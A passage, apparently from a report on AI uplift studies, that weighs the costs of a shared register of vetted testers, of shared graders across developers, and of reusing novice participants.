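A shared register of individual testers could spare experts repeated checks and let an organiser start soon after receiving a new model, when there is no time to vet anyone. But a person wrongly refused by the register would lose access to every organiser using it, rather than being able to apply to another, so the register would need an appeals process. Those organisers would also all accept a malicious person who got onto the register. The register would be worth stealing because it would list people with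 access to dangerous information.

Sharing graders would also concentrate knowledge. If the same 50 graders served every developer, fewer people would be exposed to hazardous material, but each would know the weaknesses of several companies' models. Their habits of judgement, including any blind spots they shared, would affect every developer's results.

A shared pool would not work for novices, because taking part gives them experience. A person who has spent eight weeks in Active Site's laboratory is no longer a beginner, and someone who has planned one fictional attack would be better at planning the next. Participants who know one another may also trade advice, which McCaslin and colleagues list among the common problems of uplift studies. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended recruiting from scattered places for that reason. Organisers can reuse their vetted graders,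 but they need new novices for every trial, and each condition they add makes novices harder to find.
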